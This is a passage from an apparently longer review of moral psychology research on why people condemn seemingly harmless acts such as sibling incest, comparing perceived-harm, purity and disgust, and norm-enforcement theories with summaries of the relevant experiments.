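Edward Royzman's interviews about Julie and Mark are among the best evidence that people see harm in supposedly harmless acts. In 2022, however, he and Samuel Borislow challenged the theory with examples of acts that hurt someone but that people don't consider wrong. *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* (Kürthy and Sousa, 2024) describes some of these cases. In one, a boxer hits an opponent to win a competition. In another, a woman leaves her boyfriend to have more time for her career. Participants agreed that these people had put their own interests first but denied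 that they had done anything morally wrong.

In Kürthy and Sousa's version of the second case, Jen has been dating Greg for weeks and really likes him. But she has a heavy semester ahead, and taking fewer courses would lower her chances of a summer internship. She ends the relationship, knowing that Greg will be depressed. The dyad seems complete, because Jen acts deliberately and causes Greg to suffer. Royzman and Borislow concluded that judgments of wrongness are too "capricious" and context-dependent to fit any template. They favour what they call a database of exemplars, in which people judge an act against particular examples instead of a general pattern.

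Schein and Gray's 2018 paper contains two possible answers. One is that harm produces a moral judgment only together with a broken norm and a bad feeling, and Jen has broken no norm. The other is that people excuse obvious harm when there is a mitigating feature such as self-defence, and a boxer's consent might count as one. These answers reconcile the theory with the case, but they make it less distinctive. A punch in the ring may hurt as much as a punch in a bar. If people condemn only the punch in the bar because only that punch breaks a norm, the norm explains their different verdicts.

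Kürthy and Sousa think the missing factor is injustice. In their first study, 301 Americans each judged two stories, and most saw neither injustice nor moral wrong in them. For the second, they wrote a fair and an unfair version of four stories and gave each of 888 people one version. In the unfair versions, for example, a boxer wins with an illegal punch, a woman leaves her boyfriend without explanation although he has always been considerate, and an employer lets go of two people who have worked exceptionally hard to make the business slightly more profitable.

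In all four stories, people were more likely to call the unfair version wrong. The association between version and verdict, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.84 for the boxer story but only 0.29 for the employer story.

It isn't clear that injustice alone made the difference. An illegal punch may also seem more damaging, and being left without a word may hurt more than being left with an explanation. The researchers asked whether the protagonist could foresee the harm but not how much harm there was, so Schein and Gray could argue that perceived harm also rose. Answers about injustice and moral wrong were also so closely associated (0.82 to 0.89) that some people may have treated the two questions as one. Royzman and Borislow replied that their own account fits all of Kürthy and Sousa's findings.

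The boxer and Jen are evidence that perceived harm isn't enough for condemnation. Schein and Gray's explanation of harmless violations depends on a different claim, that people hardly ever condemn an act without perceiving harm. Someone can think that the boxer did nothing wrong and still condemn incest only because it seems dangerous. These cases therefore weaken dyadic morality more as a general theory of moral judgment than as an explanation of why people condemn Julie and Mark.

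### Whether the theory could fail

Critics writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) object that the theory defines harm so broadly that a strong claim becomes weak. It would be surprising if people who condemn a family for eating a dog thought that someone got hurt, but much less surprising if they saw some harm in a sense that includes damage to souls, society or tradition.

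The objection is most serious when the victim is a value, such as sanctity. Schein and Gray discuss an Indian informant who said that a widow who eats "hot" food will lose her sanctity. They treat sanctity as an intermediary, a vulnerable thing between the act and the eventual suffering. If damage to sanctity were enough to count as harm, anyone who called an act impure would automatically have perceived harm, and no observation could count against the theory. Schein and Gray avoid this problem by adding that the loss leads to real suffering for the widow. They say their prediction about intermediaries still needs testing.

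Their main reply is that participants, not researchers, should decide what is harmful. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, which gives their side of the dispute, adds that their experiments used the stories and definitions of moral foundations theory, a rival account on which purity is one of several separate moral concerns. They expect exceptions, in which people condemn an act they see as harmless, to be rare, unstable and hard to maintain without effortful reasoning. This prediction would be false if many people who answered intuitively condemned the dog-eating family and saw no harm to anyone, including the dog and the family's souls.

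People who oppose genetically modified food whatever its benefits seemed to be exceptions to this view, and other researchers had suggested that disgust explained their opposition. In Gray and Schein's data, however, perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in condemnation of such food as disgust did, and the absolute opponents were especially likely to connect their condemnation with harm. But many people worry that eating modified food could affect their health. In the stories about incest and cannibalism that Stanley and colleagues used, disgust was more closely related to condemnation than perceived risk was.

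In another study, ratings of harm had a correlation of 0.70 with condemnation of purity violations such as rolling in urine. Squaring that gives 0.49, so the harm ratings account for about half of the variation in condemnation. This is a strong relationship for a questionnaire, but other influences could still matter a lot, and a correlation doesn't show which judgment came first. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) go further and deny that purity is a coherent concept.

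Researchers could test this more strictly by avoiding the word "harm" and asking how likely Julie and Mark are to stop speaking to each other, or to need a therapist within five years. High estimates would suggest that people really expect damage, rather than just using "harmful" to mean "bad".

Schein and Gray also complain that psychologists have built theories on bizarre stories, which they compare to building a model of mammals from the platypus. When they asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named something harmful, such as murder or abuse. This is a fair warning about what is typical, but the platypus still shows that a mammal can lay eggs. Similarly, if even a minority of people condemn an act they sincerely think harmless, some condemnation needs an explanation other than perceived harm.

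### False beliefs and overextended rules

Dr. Kellogg, the creator of the breakfast cereal, condemned masturbation partly on the authority of a writer who thought it had done humanity more damage than plague, war or smallpox. Someone who believed this and objected to masturbation was correctly applying a rule against harm to a false belief. A person who overgeneralizes knows the act is harmless and applies the rule anyway. Medical evidence should change the first person's verdict, but the second person already knows the facts.

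Schein and Gray use the history of masturbation to argue that changes in perceived harm lead to changes in morality. In their account, people in the ancient world tolerated it, and the outrage began in the early 1700s after an anonymous pamphlet described its terrible effects. The outrage faded as sex became a more normal subject and people learned of the damage that shame can do. But the pamphlet's full title already called masturbation a "heinous sin", so its author may have condemned the act first and added the claims about disease afterwards. As with the laboratory studies, it is hard to tell from this history whether perceived harm causes the condemnation or only justifies it.

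This view is clearly different from overgeneralization if perceiving harm means believing that harm occurred or was likely, but Schein and Gray sometimes use the phrase more loosely. They compare people who condemn incest with people who are afraid of flying. A nervous passenger may agree that the plane is safe and still perceive danger, and couldn't explain the fear without mentioning danger. In the same way, they argue, people can't stop seeing harm in incest, even when an experimenter argues that there is none.

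The comparison makes it easier to understand why arguments fail, but it also brings the theory close to its competitor. A passenger who accepts the safety statistics can stay afraid without a reason, much as Cushman's cached value stays negative after a person has accepted that an act did no harm. The two views still give different explanations for the reactions of people who doubt that Julie and Mark will be fine. When people accept that the siblings will be fine but still feel uneasy, the views differ only on whether the unease is about somebody's suffering or about the act itself. Cushman's work with stage knives and fake guns suggests that an act can upset people even when they know that nobody will suffer.

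## The view that purity is a moral concern of its own

People who condemn incest often call it disgusting before they mention any harm. According to the purity view, disgust can be their whole objection, and they would condemn the act even if they were certain it harmed nobody.

Disgust may have evolved because it prevents harm, but purity is still a separate motive if the person judging isn't concerned about harm. Hunger evolved because bodies need energy, yet a hungry person can want lunch without thinking about energy. Similarly, someone disgusted by incest may never think about the risk of sick children.

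### Disgust and the moral codes

In 1999, Paul Rozin and three other psychologists matched three emotions with three moral codes that Richard Shweder had described. They paired anger with autonomy (people's rights), contempt with community (duties to the group), and disgust with divinity (purity). Students in the United States and Japan read short descriptions of violations and chose the fitting emotion from either words or photographs of faces. Most of their choices followed the proposed pairs.

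The choice of stories may explain part of the result for disgust. One violation of divinity was eating rotten meat, which would disgust even someone with no moral opinion about it. In 2014, Edward Royzman and four colleagues used violations of divinity that involved nothing likely to carry disease, and people mostly responded with anger.

Jonathan Haidt, one of Rozin's co-authors, later developed moral foundations theory with several colleagues. According to the theory, people have several evolved moral systems, each of which responds to a different kind of event. The original five concern harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this account, the purity system began as a defence against poisonous food and infectious corpses, and later came to respond to symbolic contamination as well, including acts that seem unnatural or offensive to God.

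The theory's proponents measure concern for purity with a questionnaire that includes items on chastity, God's approval, and whether people should avoid doing disgusting things even if no one is harmed. In a related test, people say how much money they would want to crawl around naked on stage and urinate as part of a performance. Gray and colleagues point out that people may name a high price only because they would hate doing it.

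### Growing up with a sibling

Incest provides the best evidence that a specific aversion can lead to condemnation. Children whose parents are siblings are more likely than other children to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so natural selection should favour people who avoid sex with their siblings. Nobody can see genes, so the aversion must depend on something people can observe. In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that growing up together creates the aversion.

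In a 2003 study, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested this idea by asking students how wrong it was for other people to commit incest, since people may be reluctant to discuss their own feelings about a sibling. Students who had lived longer in childhood with a sibling of the opposite sex condemned incest between siblings more strongly, whether or not the two were genetically related.

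Their 2007 study distinguished two cues that a child could use to identify a sibling. One is seeing their mother care for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a brother or sister. The other is the number of years the children have lived together. For people who had seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn, years together made little difference to their aversion. Younger siblings can't have seen this, and their aversion increased with the time they had spent living together. The same cues predicted how much people were willing to do for the sibling.

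A rule that parents teach doesn't easily explain this pattern, because parents presumably teach it to all their children. Differences in medical knowledge don't explain it either. But people who lived with a sibling for many years may find it easier to imagine how sex would ruin the relationship. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare people who expect the same amount of damage to the relationship.

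The theory also needs to explain why an aversion to sex with one's own sibling makes people condemn Julie and Mark. Ayars's oyster example illustrates that being repelled by something isn't enough to make people condemn it in others. Even if the theory is right about incest, it can't explain why people condemn eating a dead dog, because that explanation would need a different kind of aversion.

### How purity judgments differ from harm judgments

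If purity is a separate motive, judgments about it may follow different rules from judgments about harm. In 2011, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe tested this with stories about accidents. In one, someone serves peanuts to a cousin without knowing about the cousin's allergy. In another, someone has sex with a long-lost sibling without knowing that they are related. People treated ignorance as less of an excuse for the incest than for the poisoning. Although only the poisoning made anyone ill, they judged the accidental incest to be more wrong.

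Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, published their plan and then repeated one of these experiments with 400 people, five times the original number. Each person read one of the four stories and rated how wrong the act was from 1 to 7. Ignorance lowered the ratings considerably for incest but much more for poisoning, and the difference was slightly larger than in the original experiment.

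The result is hard to explain with the theory of dyadic morality, which treats harm as something an agent does intentionally to a victim. On that theory, neither accident should seem very wrong, and it isn't obvious why the incest should seem worse. The cousin in the other story also suffers, which weakens a possible defense that the incest seems worse because learning the truth would devastate the siblings.

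Sweetman and Newman suggest another explanation, that incest is so strange that it distracts readers from what the person knew. *Attentional efficiency does not explain the mental state × domain effect* tested this and rejected it. People may instead care more about intent when an act affects someone else. In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, a 2013 study, intent mattered less for acts people did to themselves than for acts they did to others. Many standard purity violations are things people do to their own bodies, so who is affected may explain part of the difference between purity and harm. That explanation works less well for incest, which involves two people.

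Joshua Rottman and Young found another difference, in how people respond to quantity. People think it is worse to starve many goats than to starve one, but they condemn someone for having sex with a goat even once. If they were judging the animals' suffering, the number should matter in both cases. Gray and colleagues reply that such rare behaviour reveals a lot about a person's character the first time it happens. They also cite evidence that people expect those who commit purity violations to harm others later, so someone who condemns a single act of bestiality may be worried about what the offender will do next.

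A third comparison is between anger and disgust. In 2007, Roberto Gutierrez and Roger Giner-Sorolla varied whether an act broke a taboo and whether it harmed someone. Anger and disgust tend to rise together, so the researchers separated them statistically. Disgust depended more on the taboo, and anger more on the harm. This supports the idea that people respond to two different features of an act, but it doesn't show which response leads them to condemn it. Gray and colleagues describe other research in which condemnation of both kicking a pet dog and eating one was more closely related to anger than to disgust.

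Nichols's 2002 experiments are a better test of condemnation, because he compared the dinner guest who spits in his glass with guests whose bad manners weren't disgusting. People treated the spitting more like a moral wrong. Those who were less easily disgusted thought the spitting was less serious and were more willing to accept it if the host allowed it. Nichols proposes that a norm gains moral force when it forbids something that already upsets people. On this account, a disgusting act that broke no norm wouldn't necessarily seem wrong.

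Royzman and two colleagues examined a similar case in 2009, in which a guest spits into a napkin. Landy and Goodwin (2015) report in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that people's judgments depended more on whether they thought the spitting had negatively affected someone than on how disgusting they found it. Watching a fellow guest spit is unpleasant, so the act isn't entirely harmless. A case in which the diner is alone would better test whether people condemn harmless acts.

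### One word for many concerns

Gray and colleagues object that purity is too vague to explain any of these results. They reviewed 158 papers from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity and found about nine different ideas among the definitions. Disgust appeared in 87% of the papers, avoiding disease in 82% and sexual restraint in 78%. About half mentioned the natural order, respect for God or the integrity of the soul. Fewer mentioned self-control, clean thoughts or simply being a good person. The average definition combined three or four of these ideas, and researchers often defined purity one way and measured it another.

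About three quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm. Gray and colleagues argue that purity has become a name for whatever is left after excluding obvious harm to other people. They compare it to a category of all animals that aren't cats, which would include both worms and eagles. A theory about such a category is hard to refute, because its defenders can always switch to a different example. When Americans rated the standard stories, they found the purity violations less alike than violations involving harm or loyalty.

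Another problem is that researchers have compared murder with purity cases such as eating pizza off a corpse, which is much stranger and much less serious. Gray and Jonathan Keeney made this criticism in 2015, and Gray and colleagues report that differences between purity and harm disappear when studies control for strangeness and severity. Severity alone doesn't explain Young and Saxe's result, however. People judged accidental incest more wrong than accidental poisoning, but they should have judged it less wrong if incest simply seemed less serious.

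Rottman and Young deliberately left strangeness uncontrolled because they regard it as a feature of purity violations. That is a reasonable description of the acts, but without the control, we can't tell whether people are responding to the impurity or the strangeness. It would help to include acts that are strange but not degrading. For example, wearing a saucepan to work every day is very odd, but few people would think it immoral. If ratings confirmed this for a range of acts as strange as the impure ones, strangeness alone couldn't explain why people condemn impure acts.

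Moral foundations theorists have also revised their questionnaire. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues reported that its purity items formed a distinct group in 19 populations, meaning people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. This is some evidence that people connect the ideas that Gray and colleagues separate, but religion could produce the same pattern if believers value both chastity and reverence. Gray and colleagues had raised this objection to the earlier questionnaire, and had also criticized it for asking about chastity but not about liberals' concern for an unspoiled environment.

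Gray and colleagues' strongest evidence that purity and harm are not distinct comes from people's ratings of the stories that Haidt and others had used. Ratings of harm and impurity were very strongly correlated (0.89), and people rated the harmful acts as more impure than the supposedly impure ones. Gray and colleagues conclude that "impure" is sometimes just another word for "immoral". But the same could be true of "harmful", in which case the correlation would show only that people use both words for acts they dislike.

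The critique weakens the claim that one purity system underlies the condemnation of incest, dog-eating and blasphemy much more than it weakens narrower theories. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, for example, can explain an aversion to sex with siblings without a general concept of purity. Gray and colleagues themselves recommend studying disease avoidance separately, although they doubt it could explain everything researchers have called impure.

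### Disgust as a companion and as a cause

Landy and Goodwin distinguish three claims about disgust. It may follow from the judgment that an act is wrong, make that judgment harsher, or make people condemn an act they would otherwise consider innocent. The first requires only that disgust accompany condemnation, while the other two require it to be a cause.

There is good evidence that disgust and condemnation are linked. People say that moral violations disgust them, especially violations of purity. After reading about a wrong, they are more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to condemn more harshly. The correlation was 0.23, so differences in disgust sensitivity account for about 5% of the differences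 in condemnation.

Even this evidence has limits. In everyday English, "disgusted" can mean "angry", and some researchers think that a disgusted face is a deliberate signal of disapproval. In one study, the faces of people listening to descriptions of purity violations showed anger and even smiles more often than disgust. *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, by Landy and Piazza, also describes a view on which disgust accompanies wrongdoing only when the act involves something disgusting anyway, such as gore.

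To test whether disgust leads people to condemn an act, researchers have made them feel disgusted by something unrelated to it. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word. People judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained the word. When it appeared in a description of a student choosing topics for discussion, some even thought the student had done something wrong. In later experiments, Simone Schnall and colleagues induced disgust with a foul smell, a filthy desk and a film scene of a man searching a dirty toilet for drugs.

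Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies, many of them unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the average ratings of disgusted people and others, divided by the typical spread of ratings. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small.

| Studies | Effect of disgust (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 studies | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published studies | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
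| 19 unpublished studies | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published studies, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| 13 studies of morally neutral acts | 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.37 |

The correction allows for the possibility that journals tend to publish small studies only when they find an effect. Without that bias, the results of small studies should fall evenly on both sides of the average. The published results didn't, so Landy and Goodwin used a statistical procedure that added ten hypothetical missing studies to restore the balance. With those studies included, the effect disappeared. Even the uncorrected effect of 0.11 accounts for only 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments, and it was no larger for purity violations than for other wrongs.

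The result for neutral acts better supports the idea that disgust can create condemnation, but it comes from few studies, and the unpublished ones again found a smaller effect. The methods may also have inflated both effects. People made to sit at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and people shown the film may disapprove of the drug user. Either reaction, rather than disgust, could make them more critical.

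Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues replied that the meta-analysis had confirmed most of their findings. Landy and Goodwin had found larger effects for tastes and smells, and in several of Schnall's original experiments only people who paid close attention to their bodily sensations became harsher. An average across all methods and people could hide effects like these.

Later experiments tested both possibilities. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, by Donnellan, Ebersole, Narr and their co-authors, reports that among 1,412 people, disgust didn't directly make judgments harsher, and sensitivity to bodily states made no difference. The evidence for an effect of taste depended heavily on a 2011 experiment with 57 people, in which those who drank a bitter herbal drink condemned wrongs much more harshly than those who drank water (*d* = 1.09). *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust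 on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, reports 11 repeats of that experiment with a total of 1,137 people. Participants judged six stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog.

People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust. But their judgments of wrongness averaged 70.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 68.9 for people who drank water and 71.3 for those who drank fruit punch. One analysis found that the bitter drink made people significantly harsher than water did, but disgust is an unlikely explanation because people who drank the punch were at least as harsh.

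There is still little evidence on smell. In *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 36 Chinese students judged the same acts while smelling strawberry, fish or plain water. They condemned cruelty more when they smelled fish than when they smelled strawberry, but the smell didn't affect their judgments of impure acts such as drinking urine. This pattern is the opposite of what moral foundations theory predicts.

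These experiments make it unlikely that a passing feeling of disgust has much effect on moral judgment, but they are weaker evidence about disgust at the act itself. A person who reads about Julie and Mark knows what is disgusting them, and that disgust may be stronger and more relevant than disgust from a bitter drink.

In 2011, Royzman, Goodwin and a colleague wrote stories in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's views on what the person should do depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or sympathy. This shows that concern about harm can outweigh disgust, but disgust might still be enough to condemn incest when no harm is at stake.

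A stronger test would change how disgusting the act itself seems without changing how much harm people expect. An experiment that Gray and colleagues describe came close by giving people propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal. The drug didn't directly reduce condemnation of purity violations, but there was an indirect effect. People who took it found the acts less disgusting, and people who found the acts less disgusting condemned them less. The experimenters controlled only who took the drug, though, so the link between disgust and condemnation is still a correlation. Perceived harm also predicted condemnation in the same experiment.

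## The view that people uphold shared norms whether or not breaking them does harm

Many mourners would object to a man who kept his baseball cap on at a funeral. A cap isn't disgusting and can't injure anyone, so neither concern about purity nor fear of harm easily explains the objection. According to the norm-enforcement view, the mourners object because he is breaking a rule that everyone else is keeping. If custom required caps at funerals, they would object to a bare head.

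### Acquiring rules and enforcing them

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, describe two linked mechanisms that they think all people are born with. The first detects signs that a rule is in force in the child's community, infers what the rule is, and passes it to the second. The second stores the rule, motivates the child to follow it, detects violations, and motivates the child to punish them. Children acquire rules automatically and can't choose not to, although this may stop after adolescence.

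In the model, a rule need not prevent harm. The same store can hold rules about food, burial and deference to important people alongside rules against hitting. Sripada and Stich also think that both motives are intrinsic, meaning that people want to keep the rules and punish offenders as ends in themselves. One of their examples is a traveller who tips at a highway restaurant he will never visit again.

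On this account, someone who has acquired a norm against incest will want to condemn Julie and Mark even if they believe everything in the story. The norm can also cover relationships that carry no biological danger. In some societies, people count marriage to anyone in their own tribal group as incest, though a less serious kind than sex within the nuclear family. In Roman Egypt, by contrast, some brothers and sisters married openly.

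The main evidence for an intrinsic motive to punish comes from economic games. In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 people play in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a shared project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If all four invested everything, each got 32 units. If one player kept everything while the other three invested everything, that player got 44 and the others got 24. Players could then pay one unit to reduce another member's earnings by three. The groups changed after every round and nobody knew who the others were, so players had nothing to gain by punishing. Yet 84% of them punished at least once in six rounds, and 34% did so five times or more.

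But the player who invested nothing had cost each of the others eight units. The experiment is good evidence that people punish without expecting to gain, but much weaker evidence that they would punish someone who had harmed nobody. In later experiments, observers who had lost nothing also paid to punish, but they were responding to unfair treatment of another player.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, adds that people seldom sacrifice anything to punish a stranger's offence outside the laboratory when nobody is watching. In an experiment the researcher is always watching, and some players may want to make a good impression. Heyes accepts that people want to punish for its own sake, but she doubts that they inherit a mechanism specifically for norms. She thinks they rely on general processes of learning and reward, and on ideas about rules that they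 learn from other people. Her account resembles Cushman's cached values, with other people's disapproval as the bad outcome. A person could condemn a harmless act on either account.

A more serious weakness is that the model doesn't explain why people care so much more about some norms than others. Incest and eating with one's hands both break norms, but few people find them equally wrong. Sripada and Stich say that a violation must be salient and severe enough to make people want to punish it, but they don't explain what makes a harmless violation severe. They may have to appeal to disgust or perceived harm to explain it.

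### How young children react to broken rules

Games are a better place to look for a motive unrelated to harm, because a wrong move in a game need not harm anyone. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught German children a game called daxing, in which players use a wooden bat to push a block across a foam board and into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet called Max then arrived, said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In other tasks, the experimenter presented two actions as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

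The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. The three-year-olds were more likely to protest in the language of rules ("No! It does not go like this!") when Max made a mistake in a game than when he did the same thing outside a game. The two-year-olds seldom talked about rules, but when the researchers also counted simple commands such as "Take the stick!" as objections, the two-year-olds objected more to the mistake too.

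In a second experiment, 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max always ignored the game and built something, and only his announcement beforehand varied. The children protested far more if he had said he would play the game than if he had said he would build. His announcement accounted for about half of the variation in protests about rules, after allowing for differences between the children. Another 24 two-year-olds, who learned a simpler game, showed the same pattern more weakly.

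So three-year-olds will uphold a rule that has no purpose outside the game, but it is less clear whether they condemn Max. Someone who moves a bishop sideways isn't playing chess, but that doesn't make them wicked. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* similarly objects that rules which define a game aren't social norms, and that experiments with them reveal little about how social norms develop. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much these protests reveal. Max said he would dax and then did something else, so the children may have been correcting him as they would if he had called a cow a horse.

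Children also infer norms that nobody has taught them. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and two colleagues had an adult perform an action without indicating by word or gesture that it was the right thing to do. Three-year-olds still inferred a norm and objected when somebody else broke it. According to Hardecker and colleagues (2023), children infer norms even when the adult is obviously making up the action with objects from a trash bag.

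Three-year-olds don't impose every rule on everyone, however. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues (2016) gave 96 of them the chance to agree on arbitrary rules with a group of puppets. The children later enforced a rule only against puppets that had agreed to it, not those that had dissented or hadn't known about it. Perhaps children who see someone act purposefully assume that everybody does it that way, unless they have watched a group make the rule for itself.

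Steven Roberts and his colleagues studied older children and adults, using two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, a Hibble played with the kind of toy that Glerks usually played with. Children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad to differ from one's group in this way, though less so as they got older, and adults didn't share this view. Heyes reports that children who disapproved of someone for listening to the other group's music gave reasons such as "that's not allowed", although they had been told only what each group usually listened to.

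These children may have believed that things should be as they usually are, rather than defending a social norm. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a later series of studies with 747 people, children aged 4 to 9 also said it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind, even though animals can't betray the customs of a community. The psychologists Tworek and Cimpian attribute this belief partly to the way people explain regularities. Someone who thinks people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlooks the history of the custom, will easily conclude that giving roses is good. Their five studies, with 629 children and adults, supported this explanation.

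### Harms that depend on permission

If people care about norms in themselves, a rule against an act should affect how they judge it even when the harm stays the same. Kelly and colleagues tested this with six pairs of stories. In one pair, a sergeant physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, leaving some with injuries that last a week or more. The Pentagon has forbidden the abuse in one version, while in the other it has issued no such order and his superiors say the abuse is acceptable. In another pair, a teacher spanks a boy for repeatedly hitting other children.

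| Act | Said it was OK when it was forbidden | Said it was OK when it wasn't forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

More people accepted each act when no rule forbade it. The two versions of each case describe the same injuries, so the rule itself seems to matter. But in four of the six cases most people condemned the act even without a rule, as Turiel would expect. The results are strong evidence against the claim that people always treat harm as wrong whatever the authorities say, and weaker evidence against the claim that they usually do.

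The prohibition may also change more than whether the abuse breaks a rule. A sergeant who ignores an order is disobedient as well as violent, and readers may assume that the Pentagon banned the abuse because it was more dangerous or less useful than people had thought.

Researchers in Turiel's tradition have long held that people weigh several concerns in complicated cases. Someone might think that spanking a boy hurts him but protects the children he hits, and let the school decide which matters more. Paulo Sousa, who has defended a similar position, and two colleagues criticized the 2007 study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Sousa holds that people treat harm as a moral wrong when it seems unjust, a view he later tested with Kürthy. On this view, commandos who have accepted rough training may get hurt without suffering an injustice, but a sergeant who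 defies an order that protects them treats them unjustly. Sousa's view preserves the link between morality and justice but gives up the idea that harm alone is enough for people to see an act as a moral wrong.

One story, which had no victim, described people who eat parts of their dead relatives' bodies as a funeral ritual. When the people belonged to a foreign culture that traditionally did this, 74% of participants said it was OK, compared with 56% when they were a small group of Americans in Northern California. The act is presumably about as disgusting in California and no more harmful, so the difference is easier to explain if participants judged each group by its own society's norms. Even so, more than half accepted the ritual in California, where it breaks one of the strongest American taboos.

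### Why people might care about rules in themselves

Condemning someone takes effort and can make an enemy, so it is puzzling that people do it when nobody has been hurt. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* describes one possible benefit, which is that shared norms help group members coordinate and recognize one another. Other researchers have proposed more specific benefits.

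Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argued in 2013 that moral rules help bystanders choose sides. Suppose two villagers quarrel and ten others must decide whom to support. If they always back the stronger party, they create a bully who can win every later quarrel. If they back their friends, they may split evenly, and the quarrel becomes a long fight between two groups of six. But if they all oppose whoever broke a known rule, eleven people face one and the fight ends quickly. The content of the rule matters less than whether everyone uses the same one to choose a side.

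This theory easily explains why people condemn harmless acts, since a rule can coordinate bystanders without preventing any harm. It has more trouble explaining why so many moral rules do forbid harm. The story of Julie and Mark is also hard for it to explain, because they have no dispute with anyone and nobody else in the story knows what they did. DeScioli and Kurzban could reply that bystanders have to settle which acts are wrong before a dispute begins, so they react to any violation they hear about.

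Breaking a rule can also be evidence of bad character. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a town are untrustworthy, and half of them would break a certain harmless rule, compared with only 5% of the trustworthy people. Then 50 untrustworthy people and 45 trustworthy ones break it, so a rule-breaker is more likely than not to be untrustworthy. If 40% of the trustworthy people broke it instead, only 12% of the rule-breakers (50 of 410) would be untrustworthy. This might explain why people condemn incest more than bad table manners, which many decent people have. If so, we would also expect people to stop condemning a harmless act as it becomes common among people they respect.

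People distinguish between a bad act and a bad person. In a scenario from a 2011 study by David Tannenbaum, Eric Uhlmann and Daniel Diermeier, a man learns that his girlfriend has been unfaithful and beats either her or her cat. People thought it was worse to beat the woman, but they had a lower opinion of the man who beat the cat. The cat suffers, so this isn't a harmless violation. But someone who says that what Julie and Mark did was wrong may similarly mean that only untrustworthy people would do it. If the worry is that such people will hurt someone later, the judgment is still motivated by concern about harm.

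*Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) tries to explain why many societies condemn pleasures such as sex, rich food, alcohol, and even music and dance. Cooperation often brings benefits only in the long run, so people need self-control to resist cheating for a quick gain. A man who gets drunk every night may hurt nobody today, but his neighbours may think he is losing the restraint that keeps him faithful, hard-working and peaceful. They condemn his drinking because they expect it to make him less cooperative, and they admire fasting and modesty because these seem to strengthen self-control.

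This explanation still involves harm, but the harm is indirect. The drinker may later cheat, neglect or attack other people, although a story about a quiet evening's drinking would not mention them. Fitouchi and colleagues therefore deny that people need a separate concern for purity to condemn such pleasures. Their theory is also closer to the perceived-harm view than to norm enforcement, since the neighbours object to what drinking does to people, and not just to a breach of the rule against it. On this theory, the neighbours should stop condemning a pleasure if they become convinced that it has no effect on self-control.

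The theory fits drunkenness better than it fits the standard stories. A family that eats its dead dog once and a man who washes his hands and then eats with them don't appear to be losing control of their appetites. Julie and Mark do indulge a desire, but they show restraint by discussing it, taking two precautions and deciding not to repeat it.

The journal published the article with 28 commentaries. One group of commentators agreed that purity and cooperation are connected, but thought a broader theory of cooperation would explain the connection better. Others asked about the role of self-interest, and Zhu and Liu (2023), in *Moral emotions underlie puritanical morality*, emphasized emotion. Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023), in *The puritanical moral contract*, responded to these points and to questions about cultural variation and ordinary people's beliefs about self-control.

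Whether the theory is about harm depends on those beliefs. If people condemn gluttony because they think it makes others unreliable, they are concerned about harm. If they condemn it without any such belief, self-control may explain how the norm spread through their society, but it doesn't explain why they object now. They could simply be enforcing a norm they learned as children.

### Rules that never prevented harm

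The rules of daxing never protected anyone, so a child who tells Max that he is daxing wrongly isn't overgeneralizing a harm-based norm. The children in that research also seldom objected to what Max did with the blocks when he said he was only going to build. If they had been applying the rules of the game too broadly, they would have protested then as well.

The three-year-olds who saw an adult playing with objects from a trash bag wrongly believed that a norm existed, whereas the passenger at the red light was applying a real one.

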